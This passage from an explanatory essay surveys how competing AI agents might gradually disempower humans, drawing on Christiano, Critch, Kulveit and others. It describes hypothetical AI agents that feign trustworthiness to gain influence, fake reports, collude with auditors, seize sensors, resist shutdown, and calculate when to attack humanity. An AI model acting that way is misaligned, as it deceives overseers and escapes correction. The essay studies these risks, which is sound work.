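# Competing AI agents without an intelligence explosion or solved alignment: how they could gain power through politics, competition and social norms

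## The scenario and its assumptions

In this scenario, many AI agents, built by rival firms and states, take on a growing share of the world's work. A retailer's agent negotiates prices with its suppliers' agents, a ministry's agents draft regulations and summarise the public's objections to them, and a media company's agent chooses which stories several million people see. Discussions of the danger from AI often centre instead on a single machine that becomes far more capable than everyone else. Here, no agent could dominate the rest, because competitors can outbid it and its owner can replace it. But firms that hand decisions to agents do better than firms that hold back, and officials lose the habit of working without them. After some years, people still hold the offices and own the shares but decide very little. Researchers call this step-by-step loss of human influence gradual disempowerment.

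An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as buying, writing, negotiating or running software. Most current agents are built around a language model, an AI system trained on text to produce text. The philosopher Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a language model on its own is not much of an agent. It becomes one inside a larger program, where a user states an objective, the model draws up a plan, and the program carries out the plan and feeds the results back to the model for the next step.

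The scenario rests on four assumptions.

1. Capability grows without foom. Foom is a sudden capability explosion in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it outstrips everyone else. AI can still advance quickly under this assumption, and can even help to build its successors, as long as the leader's rivals stay close behind.
2. Alignment remains unsolved. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want, and developers have no reliable way to secure it. Some agents are therefore misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from those of the people they affect. A misaligned agent need not be hostile. One that maximises the hours people spend on an app bears them no ill will.
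3. Many agents compete, with one another and with people, for money, customers, computing hardware and public attention.
4. People cannot raise their own abilities as fast as developers raise those of agents.

Dropping any one of these assumptions would change the scenario. In an intelligence explosion, one system could determine the future before anyone reacted. If developers could reliably align their agents, power in the agents' hands might still serve the people they act for. Without competition, an owner who disliked what an agent was doing could switch it off and lose little. If people improved as quickly as software, they would remain worth employing and hard to outwit.

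A successful intelligence explosion would probably end in a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any challenge to itself and to control such things as taxation and territory. A world government, democratic or not, could be a singleton. In a multipolar world, many agents have the power to command resources or decide outcomes that others care about, but none can dictate to the rest. Bostrom saw dangers in both. If a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, whereas a ruinously governed state in a divided world loses ground or people to its neighbours. But independent powers may be unable to stop an arms race among themselves, or an evolutionary process that rewards traits nobody would choose. Most of the worry about competing AI agents concerns such evolutionary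 processes.

### One runaway system or an economy of rivals

The contrast took its current form in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts and the transcript of a 2011 in-person debate. Yudkowsky argued that science and writing have changed what people know and the methods they use, but the human brain has stayed the same since before farming. An AI able to rewrite its own code would have no such fixed part, because each improvement would also make it better at improving itself. In 2011 Yudkowsky pictured the result as "a brain in a box in a basement", a program built by one small team. He had earlier allowed that his argument would hold whether this rapid self-improvement, or "foom", took two years or a week.

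Hanson replied that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. A project that shut itself off from that community would have to out-innovate all of it. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would help it build better computer tools. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system years ahead of anyone else, but it displaced nobody and had lost most of its funding by the early 1970s. Hanson also listed conditions that keep competitors close together, such as leaks of information, shared standards and the need to buy inputs from one another. Competitors move further apart when a design depends on a few crucial choices or when an advantage grows with each win. Much of the disagreement was about which conditions would hold for AI.

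Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than this suggests about whether people would stay in charge without a foom. Hanson expected values to keep changing as they always have, and thought ordinary property rights would leave even unproductive survivors from an earlier age a tiny fraction of a vast income, enough to live on. Yudkowsky feared even an intelligence explosion spread over many AIs, because they could easily coordinate to "cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems". According to *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson predicts that artificial life will eventually rule the earth and that the new rulers are unlikely to resemble us much. Some of Hanson's position has dated. He thought the first AIs would be copies of human brains run on computers, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. So the case for gradual change passed to Paul Christiano,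 who restated and extended it in 2018, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The question of what happens to people in a broad economy of AIs still applies if those AIs are not brain copies.

### Why very different goals could make power useful

Nobody in the scenario builds an agent to give it power. The usual reason for expecting agents to pursue power anyway is instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. Steve Omohundro set it out in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. An agent that sells insurance and an agent that runs an election campaign have different goals, but both do better with more money, information and computing time, and both fail if somebody switches them off. This is worrying because of a further claim, that training a system to be very good at reaching goals does not guarantee that it has any particular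 goal, such as human welfare. A developer therefore cannot infer good aims from high ability.

Some philosophers doubt that power is a convergent goal. Tarsney reports that Gallow accepted that some goals are convergent but denied that the case for power had been made. Gallow added that if power is defined as something useful, the claim that it is useful becomes true but uninteresting. Thorstad examined theorems about power-seeking in reinforcement learning (training by reward) and argued that they do not strongly support fears of catastrophe. Neither claimed to show that agents would not seek power.

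Tarsney set out to prove a more general result than those theorems. In the proof, an agent chooses between two situations, each of which offers a set of lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes that the agent could bring about by some strategy, and a wider set of lotteries means more power. Since nobody knows the agent's goals, Tarsney draws them at random from any distribution that favours no outcome over another, excludes no pattern of preferences, and gives complete indifference zero probability. If situation A offers every lottery that B offers and some others, A is at least as good for every goal and better for some, so the agent is more likely than not to choose A. If A extends B's set in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly would, the agent chooses A with probability 1, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach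 it.

One situation's options rarely include all of another's, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. For such cases, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of an agent whose goals are wholly unknown. In an example with ten possible outcomes, situation A lets the agent rule out any one and leaves the other nine equally likely. Situation B lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers A, which rules that outcome out, whereas B leaves it a 1/12 chance. An agent that only wants one outcome prefers B, which gives that outcome a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9.

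Tarsney finds that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which is attractive for almost any goal. In a complex multipolar world, even the strongest agents cannot hope for that much power, and trying to seize power is risky and closes off other things they might value. Convergence may therefore predict fairly little about what agents will do in such a world. One agent's gain in power also does not always reduce another's. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are each so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings, so they all have complete power over the order at once. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way.

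Instrumental convergence alone is therefore not enough to show that many rival agents will end up with power. However, the argument need not assume that agents want power. If firms whose agents gather resources grow faster than other firms, such agents become common whatever their goals. An agent can also hold power it never sought because an owner handed that power over to save time or money.

### How agents and people improve

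The assumption that people fall behind starts from the fact that trained AI agents can be copied. A language model's learning is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which can be copied like any other computer file. A developer who has trained one capable agent can therefore run as many copies as the available computers can hold. A hospital that needs another surgeon has to find someone who has spent 25 years or more in school, university and hospital training. That surgeon's skill can't be duplicated, and the hospital loses it when the surgeon retires.

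In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson observed that AIs could copy themselves, save backups and run at varied speeds. Speed is an advantage whatever the number of copies, because an agent on faster hardware finishes the same reasoning sooner. Agents can also work through the night. Retraining further widens the gap between agents and humans. When a developer improves a model, every agent running on it can get the improvement at the next update, whereas a better way of teaching surgeons reaches hospitals one cohort at a time. Yudkowsky noted that the inventor of Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, could not rewrite his own brain to reason by it. An agent that finds a method can also write it down for thousands of others to read in seconds, and a developer can train the next model on what it wrote.

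All four advantages were at work in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question open for roughly 90 years about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, on the Euler equations for a fluid without friction, in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution to work from. The staff also collected the most useful insights from separate groups and shared them across groups. When a further trained version of the model became ready during the effort, the staff switched the agents to it.

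If the number of agents stayed near 10,000 throughout, the run took about 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 working years at 2,000 hours a year. An hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's, and many of those hours presumably went into dead ends. Still, the computing cost was modest. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gives an OpenAI researcher's estimate of several million dollars.

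According to Quanta Magazine, the agents relied heavily on a strategy that Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his doctoral adviser Diego Córdoba had developed over several years. Credit for the last step is in dispute with Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on related problems with the help of several companies' models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. This possibility points to another difference, which is that what people teach a model while working with it can end up in every later copy, but those people gain only the answer they asked for.

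The run shows how fast agents can multiply and learn, but not how they compete, because these agents all belonged to one company and were cooperating on a task that people had chosen.

People improve too, through schooling, better tools and perhaps one day medicine. Yudkowsky considered a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, and guessed that the world economy might then double in about seven years. That would be fast, but the basic pattern of growth would stay the same. People can also use agents as tools. A lawyer with ten agents gets more done than a lawyer without, but whether the lawyer keeps their influence depends on who makes the decisions and whether the lawyer can still tell when the agents are wrong.

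### Competition, politics and norms

Influence could pass to agents through three channels. The most obvious is competition. Customers and investors reward whoever delegates to agents successfully, so agents come to manage more of the world's resources. The second is politics, where agents advise officials, administer programmes and argue with voters, and so affect decisions that formally remain with people. The third is social norms, the rules of behaviour that a group keeps because its members expect them of one another. Once colleagues expect everyone to consult an agent before deciding, anyone who refuses has to justify it. Bostrom described an extreme case, a moral code whose followers favour other followers. Once enough agents had adopted the code and could monitor and enforce it, the rest would join out of self-interest, and the code could come to govern the world without anyone conquering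 it.

The evidence on these channels is of very different kinds. Written scenarios describe how one step might lead to the next. Mathematical models cover bargaining between strong and weak parties, and selection, in which the kinds of agents that are copied, funded or deployed more become more common. Experimenters have put language models in simulated markets, groups that form conventions, and conversations with voters. Records of deployed agents show how much people already delegate to them. Forecasts and measurements of AI progress bear on the four assumptions.

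## Written scenarios of influence passing to AI agents

Researchers have described two ways people could lose influence to AI agents, and their scenarios often combine them. In the power-seeking version, agents have goals that nobody meant to give them, and they gather power because it helps with those goals. For example, a hospital agent might move money into a secret account so that nobody can shut it down. In the bad-incentives version, agents do roughly what their owners ask, and people lose influence because of what markets, elections and performance targets reward. For example, a hospital agent might shorten the waiting list by making appointments harder to request. Better training might fix the first agent, but a replacement for the second would probably learn to do the same thing because the hospital rewards it.

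### Easy targets and influence-seeking agents

Paul Christiano, who restated Hanson's case for gradual change, told both versions in *What failure looks like* (2019). The bad-incentives story begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning is a powerful form of trial and error, so it improves persuasion faster than it improves this kind of help. Institutions already rely on measurable stand-ins, such as reported crime for actual crime and profit for value to customers. Christiano expects AI to widen the gap between these measures and the real goals. A police force that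 rewards fewer complaints may get better policing at first, but eventually it gets hidden failures and suppressed complaints.

No agent has to want power for this to end in lost control, but people must also fail to correct it. For a while they succeed, by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. Christiano claims that the systems eventually become too complicated for people to repair by reasoning, so the repairs also come from trial and error aimed at something easy to measure. A country that slows its use of these systems falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people do get richer, and well-informed people can disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

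In the power-seeking story, training tries out an enormous number of ways of behaving and keeps whatever scores well. An agent that wants influence for its own purposes will also score well, because doing good work gains it trust and responsibility. Its scores therefore look the same as those of an agent that simply wants to do the job.

Much depends on how often training would produce such agents, which Christiano did not know. They could be common, because influence is useful for many different goals and only a narrow range of goals would match what the developer intends. But training changes an agent gradually, and might settle on roughly the right goal before the agent is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to raise its score. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear almost every time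 even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

Once such agents exist, removing them is hard. A developer who gives more responsibility to agents that seem honest rewards them for seeming honest. Overseers have to out-think the agents they watch, and if the overseers are AI systems, training can make them seek influence too. Early on, these agents make money for their owners and give sensible advice so that more people will consult them. Their incentives change once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures, and afterwards the influence-seekers would be too capable to remove. Christiano also describes a version with no visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. Small failures might warn people in time, but a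 society that fixes small failures promptly may never see a medium-sized one.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that once people have handed the work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they could not simply take it back. They would have no other way of getting it done, and the AI workers could stop them from trying to reclaim it.

### A society that watches carefully

Christiano's next story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), is set in a much more sensible society. At the start, AI systems run factories, warehouses and investment funds and design weapons. The designs soon become too complicated for anyone to evaluate, so people judge the systems by results, and some of the results turn out to be fake. An AI financial adviser puts its client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. An AI-run factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report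 when it has no revenue. In a war game, the drones defending a city let the enemy take it if they can corrupt communications so that everything looks fine from outside.

People respond well by penalising advisers whenever a fraud comes to light, auditing the auditors, and adding so many cameras and satellites that no single source can deceive them. These measures work, but they train every system to avoid only the problems that people would later recognise. In time, machines build and maintain the sensors too. People can no longer tell true warnings from false ones, because a suspicious AI auditor always reports some danger that it cannot demonstrate in terms they understand. Finally, the systems take over the sensors and make them show good news, and the people who might have intervened are dead or powerless.

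The ending makes the distinction between the two versions less clear. These agents were trying to make the reports look good and never had a secret ambition. Once they could control the reports directly, taking control was the surest way to do that.

Christiano did not think this was the most likely outcome. The story makes alignment harder than he expected and society more competent, and he put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. In the story, the world goes from slightly strange to beyond human control in about three years. He thought a much slower pace would be significantly less frightening, because people would have longer to solve the problem. He also doubted that a real society would be so competent and unified, and thought AI systems might be committing widespread fraud long before anyone had built such good defences.

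### The production web

A week before that story appeared, Andrew Critch described a similar slide among companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He calls his network of automated firms the production web. Each step in its growth depends on further conditions.

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Firms let software manage their staff and make their decisions. | The software makes more profitable decisions than managers do, and firms that hold back lose business. |
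| Automated firms in materials, property, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with one another. | Deals between machines are faster, and together these firms can supply everything they need. |
| Regulators lose track of what the firms are doing. | Payments bypass human-run banks, or countries relax their rules to attract the firms. |
| Nobody stops the firms. | Goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers are worse off, and a shutdown would mean fighting companies that people depend on. |
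| The firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. | Their real objectives, left over from early training, give no weight to human survival. |

Critch tells the story several times with the details changed. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep up with the firms, and regulators demand detailed reports on how each company's spending benefits society. But countries with looser rules boom, and the stricter ones either follow them or become less significant. The ending is always the same, because competition to produce more keeps pushing events in one direction no matter who takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the rest. He concludes that aligning or shutting down a single company would not prevent the outcome,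 but reducing the competitive pressure on all of them might.

Christiano objected that every machine in the story is misaligned in the ordinary way. If an AI chief executive really served its shareholders, the firm would still automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as much as its rivals. It would then spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted. The AI would also tell the board what it expected to happen, and if oxygen were running short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as it had to build factories. Christiano added that preserving human values would reduce a firm's efficiency very little, so competition need not force firms to abandon them.

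Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition can lower it. In his scenario, the AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The board notices that the meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like the others to stop, but they never reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. Critch accepted that supporting people costs little in the long run, but he thought firms could gain more by ignoring human values early in the transition, when the fastest would pull ahead.

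Critch's reply shows how owners could lose track of their companies even though each agent follows instructions, but it doesn't explain why, at the end of his story, obedient agents would keep using up the oxygen after all their owners had told them to stop. That still seems to require agents with goals of their own. Such agents may well exist where nobody has solved alignment, so Christiano's objection affects the choice of remedy more than the size of the danger. If he is right, a reliable way to align each agent would prevent the production web, but if Critch is right, firms would also need a way to agree to slow down together.

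### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turned the bad-incentives version into a general argument about society. It consists of six claims.

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
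3. Both kinds of control weaken as the systems come to need people less.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make failures in the others worse.
6. If the systems drift far enough from what people want, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

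People exercise explicit control when they stop buying from a firm or vote out a government. Implicit control is harder to notice because every society has always had it. Even a dictator who cancels elections needs soldiers who will follow orders, clerks who will collect taxes and workers with earnings to tax. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control matters more.

**The economy.** In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to workers. People earn money by working, and firms make what people want because people have money to spend. If agents do the work, wages shrink, and human customers have less effect on what firms make. Strikes put less pressure on firms, and an industry that people refuse to work in can use agents instead. This requires agents that can replace people in nearly all mental work. A calculator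 does arithmetic, but people still decide what to calculate. A capable agent could do both.

Competition puts firms that keep people in charge at a disadvantage. A firm whose managers approve every investment and supplier will act more slowly than a rival whose agents decide alone, and may eventually go out of business. Firms that employ people also pay social contributions and follow rules on wages and safety, while agents bring few such costs. Expectations of automation add to the pressure. If students think agents will soon do most translation, fewer of them will train as translators, and firms will have more reason to automate the work.

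*Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an intermediate stage, in which people working alone compete with people who use AI assistants. The people with assistants might win because they work faster, even if the assistants distort their judgement. Important work could then drift away from human values before any AI agent does it alone.

But people could lose their wages and keep their wealth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) points out that people would still own the capital. If agents earn no wages, all income goes to these human owners. If agents do earn something, governments can tax it heavily. Automation would then make a small number of people extremely rich without giving machines control of the economy. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave a historical reason to doubt this in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy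 owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once owned everything became figureheads. These examples show that owners can lose their power, but they lost it to other people. Machines would have to gain control of wealth in some other way, for instance by making decisions on behalf of owners who no longer understand those decisions, or by not respecting property.

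**Culture.** Harmful ideas have always spread, but they needed people to pass them on, so a creed that ruined its followers' communities tended to disappear with them. AI agents that write, recommend and summarise can also spread ideas, so an idea could flourish even while its human followers did badly.

An early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but the character has persisted partly because models reproduce it so easily.

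People also have good reasons to use agents in their cultural lives. An AI companion has unlimited patience, and once most people get their news and entertainment through agents, anyone who refuses to use one is left out of what others are discussing. Davidson agreed that culture would lose an old safeguard, but he argued that people will decide what sells as long as they have most of the money, and that others will copy those who visibly flourish. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), Kulveit objected that economic arguments of this kind leave out where people's preferences come from. If agents shape what people want, people can get everything they ask for and still have little control.

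**The state.** States came to serve their citizens partly because they needed tax revenue and a motivated army, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to an oil state, which depends less on taxing its people and can more easily ignore them. Automated police and surveillance would remove another check on the state, which is that human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and a population can revolt.

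Elections could continue while politicians ask agents which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. Each step towards relying on agents would look reasonable at the time, because agents don't take bribes and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind rivals that put agents in charge.

This account explains how most citizens could lose power better than it explains how their rulers could. Davidson asked why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power. If alignment were solved, they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and few enough rivals to negotiate with. He thought power was more likely to concentrate in their hands. He estimated that everyone losing power despite solved alignment was about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from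 misaligned AI. He was much more sympathetic to the argument if alignment remains unsolved, because rulers would then rely on advisers that might mislead them.

### How one loss weakens the other defences

Using one social system to repair another can create new risks. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. The payments replace lost wages, but citizens now depend on the state, which no longer depends on them. If the state also regulates AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they see and believe. Stronger direct democracy would restrain the state, but AI-made culture could then influence the state's decisions by shaping what voters want.

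Influence also spreads through ordinary lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing people with agents has the same motive to lobby, and each success leaves it with more money for the next campaign. No agent needs to plan this, because AI companies already have reasons to oppose regulation and states already have reasons to race one another.

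### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms, no matter how wealthy the economy around them is.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
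|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live comfortably on investments or public payments, but agents make most economic decisions. | Agents outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and firms stop making things people need. |
| Culture | Human art and writing thrive in niches, while agents make and select most of what people see. | Machine-made ideas harm people, who can neither follow nor influence them. |
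| State | People vote and enjoy good public services but have little effect on policy. | The state treats people as a risk to manage, under laws they cannot understand. |

They compare relative disempowerment in culture to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and share it more widely, but their cultures have little influence in the states they live in.

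Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss, because incomes could rise and crime could fall while it happened. It also requires fewer assumptions than absolute disempowerment, which further requires that people own too little to compete with agents for food and energy, and that no government covers the shortfall.

Even absolute disempowerment might be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A country that could still dismiss its AI agents and train new officials, however difficult that was, would not meet the second condition. The gradual scenarios also assume uninterrupted progress in AI, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). A long pause would give people time to rebuild skills and change laws.

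Kulveit and colleagues report that in 2024 Critch gave a 50% chance, on top of other dangers from AI, that humanity would gradually cede control in a way that ends in extinction. That figure is a personal judgement, and none of these scenarios includes a calculation that could support it.

### Remedies

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could measure AI influence by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Governments could limit that influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own and taxing the revenue they generate. To strengthen people's position, Kulveit and colleagues propose faster democratic procedures, AI delegates that speak for individuals, and rules that make AI output understandable. Their most ambitious proposal is research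 into "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole civilisation of people and machines in line with human interests.

Kulveit and colleagues do not think these measures are enough. Limiting AI means giving up some of its benefits, and the greater the loss, the harder firms will try to get round the limits. If only some countries accept limits, the countries whose people have the least power may end up with the strongest economies. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be sufficient. They still believe people can intervene now.

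Davidson was less worried about the timing, because people can study a gradual problem as it appears, with help from better AI, whereas a coup or a hostile takeover may leave no time to respond. He also warned against keeping people in charge for its own sake, because a well-aligned agent might decide better than a selfish or incompetent person. But waiting is risky if alignment is unsolved. In Christiano's 2021 story, people have excellent help from AI but can no longer check it.

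### A loyal representative for everyone

Another proposal is to give each person an agent that faithfully represents them. A loyal agent could invest, negotiate and lobby for its owner as skilfully as any rival's agent, and it would cost little because software is cheap to copy. People should then keep roughly their initial share of the world's wealth and influence, even if they never coordinate. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has recommended such representatives, and *Gradual Disempowerment* lists them among its remedies.

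Kulveit thinks AI representatives for citizens would help but would not solve the problem, because companies and states would have them too. Someone who sues a large company today can sometimes outwit it, since the company's lawyers are also human. In future, that person's cheap agent might face the company's best model, running on as much computing power as the company wants to buy. Companies are also held back today because their many employees lose information and misunderstand one another. Agents that share everything would remove that handicap, while a million citizens' agents with different aims would find it harder to act together. Kulveit concludes that people also need something like a state committed to strengthening its citizens. He presents this as a bet, since nobody has a good theory of how bargaining turns out between parties of very unequal intelligence.

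However, one reader of the essay asked why a company would do things that are catastrophic for its own human shareholders. One possible answer is that boards might give up their meetings to keep pace, as they do in Critch's scenario. Another is that an agent's loyalties could be divided. A government's agent might receive one set of instructions about world peace and another about the national interest, with rival factions rewriting both, and end up serving the growth of a single institution.

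The proposal also assumes that developers can make an agent loyal. Davidson doubted that partial loyalty would last while millions of AI systems worked on the alignment problem. Systems loyal enough to make progress would make later systems more loyal, while systems disloyal enough to sabotage the work would pose the ordinary danger of power-seeking AI.

But he also described how partial loyalty could persist. About 20 companies build leading models, and hundreds more sell products based on them. Customers come to prefer agents that flatter them and play down distant risks. They decide that an agent may reasonably pursue some aims of its own, and they treat warnings as attacks on their status. Truthful agents remain on sale, but only a shrinking minority wants them. In this version, changing norms help partial loyalty persist as much as competition does.

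### Rivals that check one another

Misaligned agents would threaten one another as well as people. An agent that wants to turn the planet into paperclips cannot share it with one that wants to turn it into pencils. Either would gain by exposing the other's plot, since this would remove a competitor and win people's trust. If one agent came close to dominating the rest, the others would have reason to help people stop it.

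Rivals could make it a mistake for an AI agent to wait until it is stronger before trying to take power. In a simple model, an agent's chance of final success is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of equally strong contenders, including itself. The agent starts alone with a 1% chance of defeating humanity, and that chance doubles every year. If rivals appear slowly, it should wait. But if the number of contenders triples every year, then after three years the agent has an 8% chance of defeating humanity and is one of 27 contenders, so its overall chance is about 0.3%. It would have done better to attack immediately. A world of such agents would see repeated failed attacks, which would give people plenty of warning.

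This is a good reason to doubt that many power-seeking agents would all bide their time in secret. But it assumes that their goals leave nothing for anyone else, and an agent that would settle for a modest share has less reason to take the risk.

Rivalry also offers little protection in the bad-incentives version, because it causes the problem. When asked why the AI systems in his 2021 story did not fight one another, Christiano replied that they fight all the time in ordinary ways, as when two burger chains' marketing systems compete for customers. He agreed that people would train some systems to expose dangerous plans. This works only if people can understand what those systems explain, and in his story they no longer can.

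Rivals can also agree not to fight. In the fastest version of Critch's production web scenario, three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories. To avoid a war, they divide the planet into three sectors, and each fortifies its own. People have no part in the agreement. Such a deal needs either trust or strong defences, because an organisation that could gain a decisive advantage by striking first has little reason to keep the agreement.

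A reader of Christiano's 2019 post suggested that AI-run companies could cooperate more closely by combining their goals and becoming copies of one another. This would avoid the misunderstandings that make large human organisations inefficient. A country that allowed such mergers might outcompete countries that forbade them, until a single AI ran its whole economy. That AI could then overpower everyone else, turning a multipolar world into a singleton.

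## Theories of selection among competing AI agents

Most of the written scenarios assume that competition spreads agents that neglect people's interests. Researchers can use evolutionary theory to check this assumption by comparing how fast different kinds of agent multiply.

The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions for selection among living things. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must multiply faster than others. None of these requires genes, and AI agents meet all three. Firms give their agents different goals and limits. Developers build each model from the data, methods and often the weights of earlier ones, so traits carry over. Some agents come to run on millions of computers, while others disappear within a year.

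It is less obvious that selection favours agents that disregard people. A purchasing agent that breaks the law whenever the likely fine is smaller than the profit has every option that a law-abiding agent has and a few more, so it should earn at least as much. An agent that handles a firm's payroll and stock control is also more likely to survive budget cuts than one that a manager could switch off in an afternoon, because it is harder to remove. But a firm whose agent breaks the law can lose customers as well as pay the fine, and buyers may prefer an agent they can switch off. Which agents selection favours depends on what customers, owners and governments reward.

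Animals often help relatives, which share many of their genes, and partners who are likely to return the favour. Shared inheritance would favour help among copies of the same model, not help for people. Exchanging favours could protect people for as long as agents need something from them. The novelist Samuel Butler supposed in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on us. He compared this to our own dependence on the lower animals, which we do not always treat kindly.

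### How small advantages add up

A difference in growth rates can change shares of resources quickly. Suppose that AI agents control 1% of the world's resources and their holdings grow by 20% a year, while people control 99% and theirs grow by 3%. The ratio of the agents' holdings to people's starts at 1/99 and rises each year by a factor of 1.20/1.03, or about 1.165, so it reaches 1 after log 99/log 1.165 years, which is about 30. The agents hold 9% after 15 years, half after 30 and 99% after 60. People's share falls even though nobody takes anything from them, and after 30 years they are about 2.4 times as rich as when they started.

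Suppose that two kinds of agent compete. One grows by 20% per generation, and the other by 18% because it uses some of its resources to help people. If the first kind starts with 1% of the total, it needs about 273 generations to reach half. With a new generation every three months to a year, that would take roughly 70 to 270 years, leaving people a lot of time to notice and respond.

Both examples assume constant growth rates, which probably wouldn't hold over such periods. Agents that own half the world have less room to expand, and a government could tax them. The second example also assumes that agents gain nothing from helping people. If grateful customers raised the helpful agents' growth by two percentage points, both kinds would grow at the same rate, and with a larger increase the helpful agents would grow faster.

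### When helping people pays

However, gratitude gives helpful agents an advantage only if it benefits them more than their rivals. Suppose one family of models spends some of its resources on public health. People become healthier and build more data centres, but rival models run in those data centres too. The helpful family has used its own resources on a benefit that all its competitors share, so it still loses ground. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, look for a reward that goes mainly to the agents that help.

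A lineage of AI systems, meaning those that share weights or descend from the same ones, may benefit from helping people because its members can fail together. A fault in the weights, a hardware shortage or a forced shutdown can affect the whole lineage at once, and people then decide which systems to restore. If they favour the ones that have helped them, helping works like insurance. It puts the lineage at some disadvantage in every ordinary year but improves its chance of being restored after a disaster.

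The individual in this model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard AI model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment. An instance counts as aligned if it spends part of its resources on a service to people, whatever its motives. A self-directed instance spends all its resources on getting more instances running. A lineage passes on f, the share of its instances that are aligned.

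| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Probability of a shared failure in any one generation |
| c | Share of its resources that an aligned instance spends on people |
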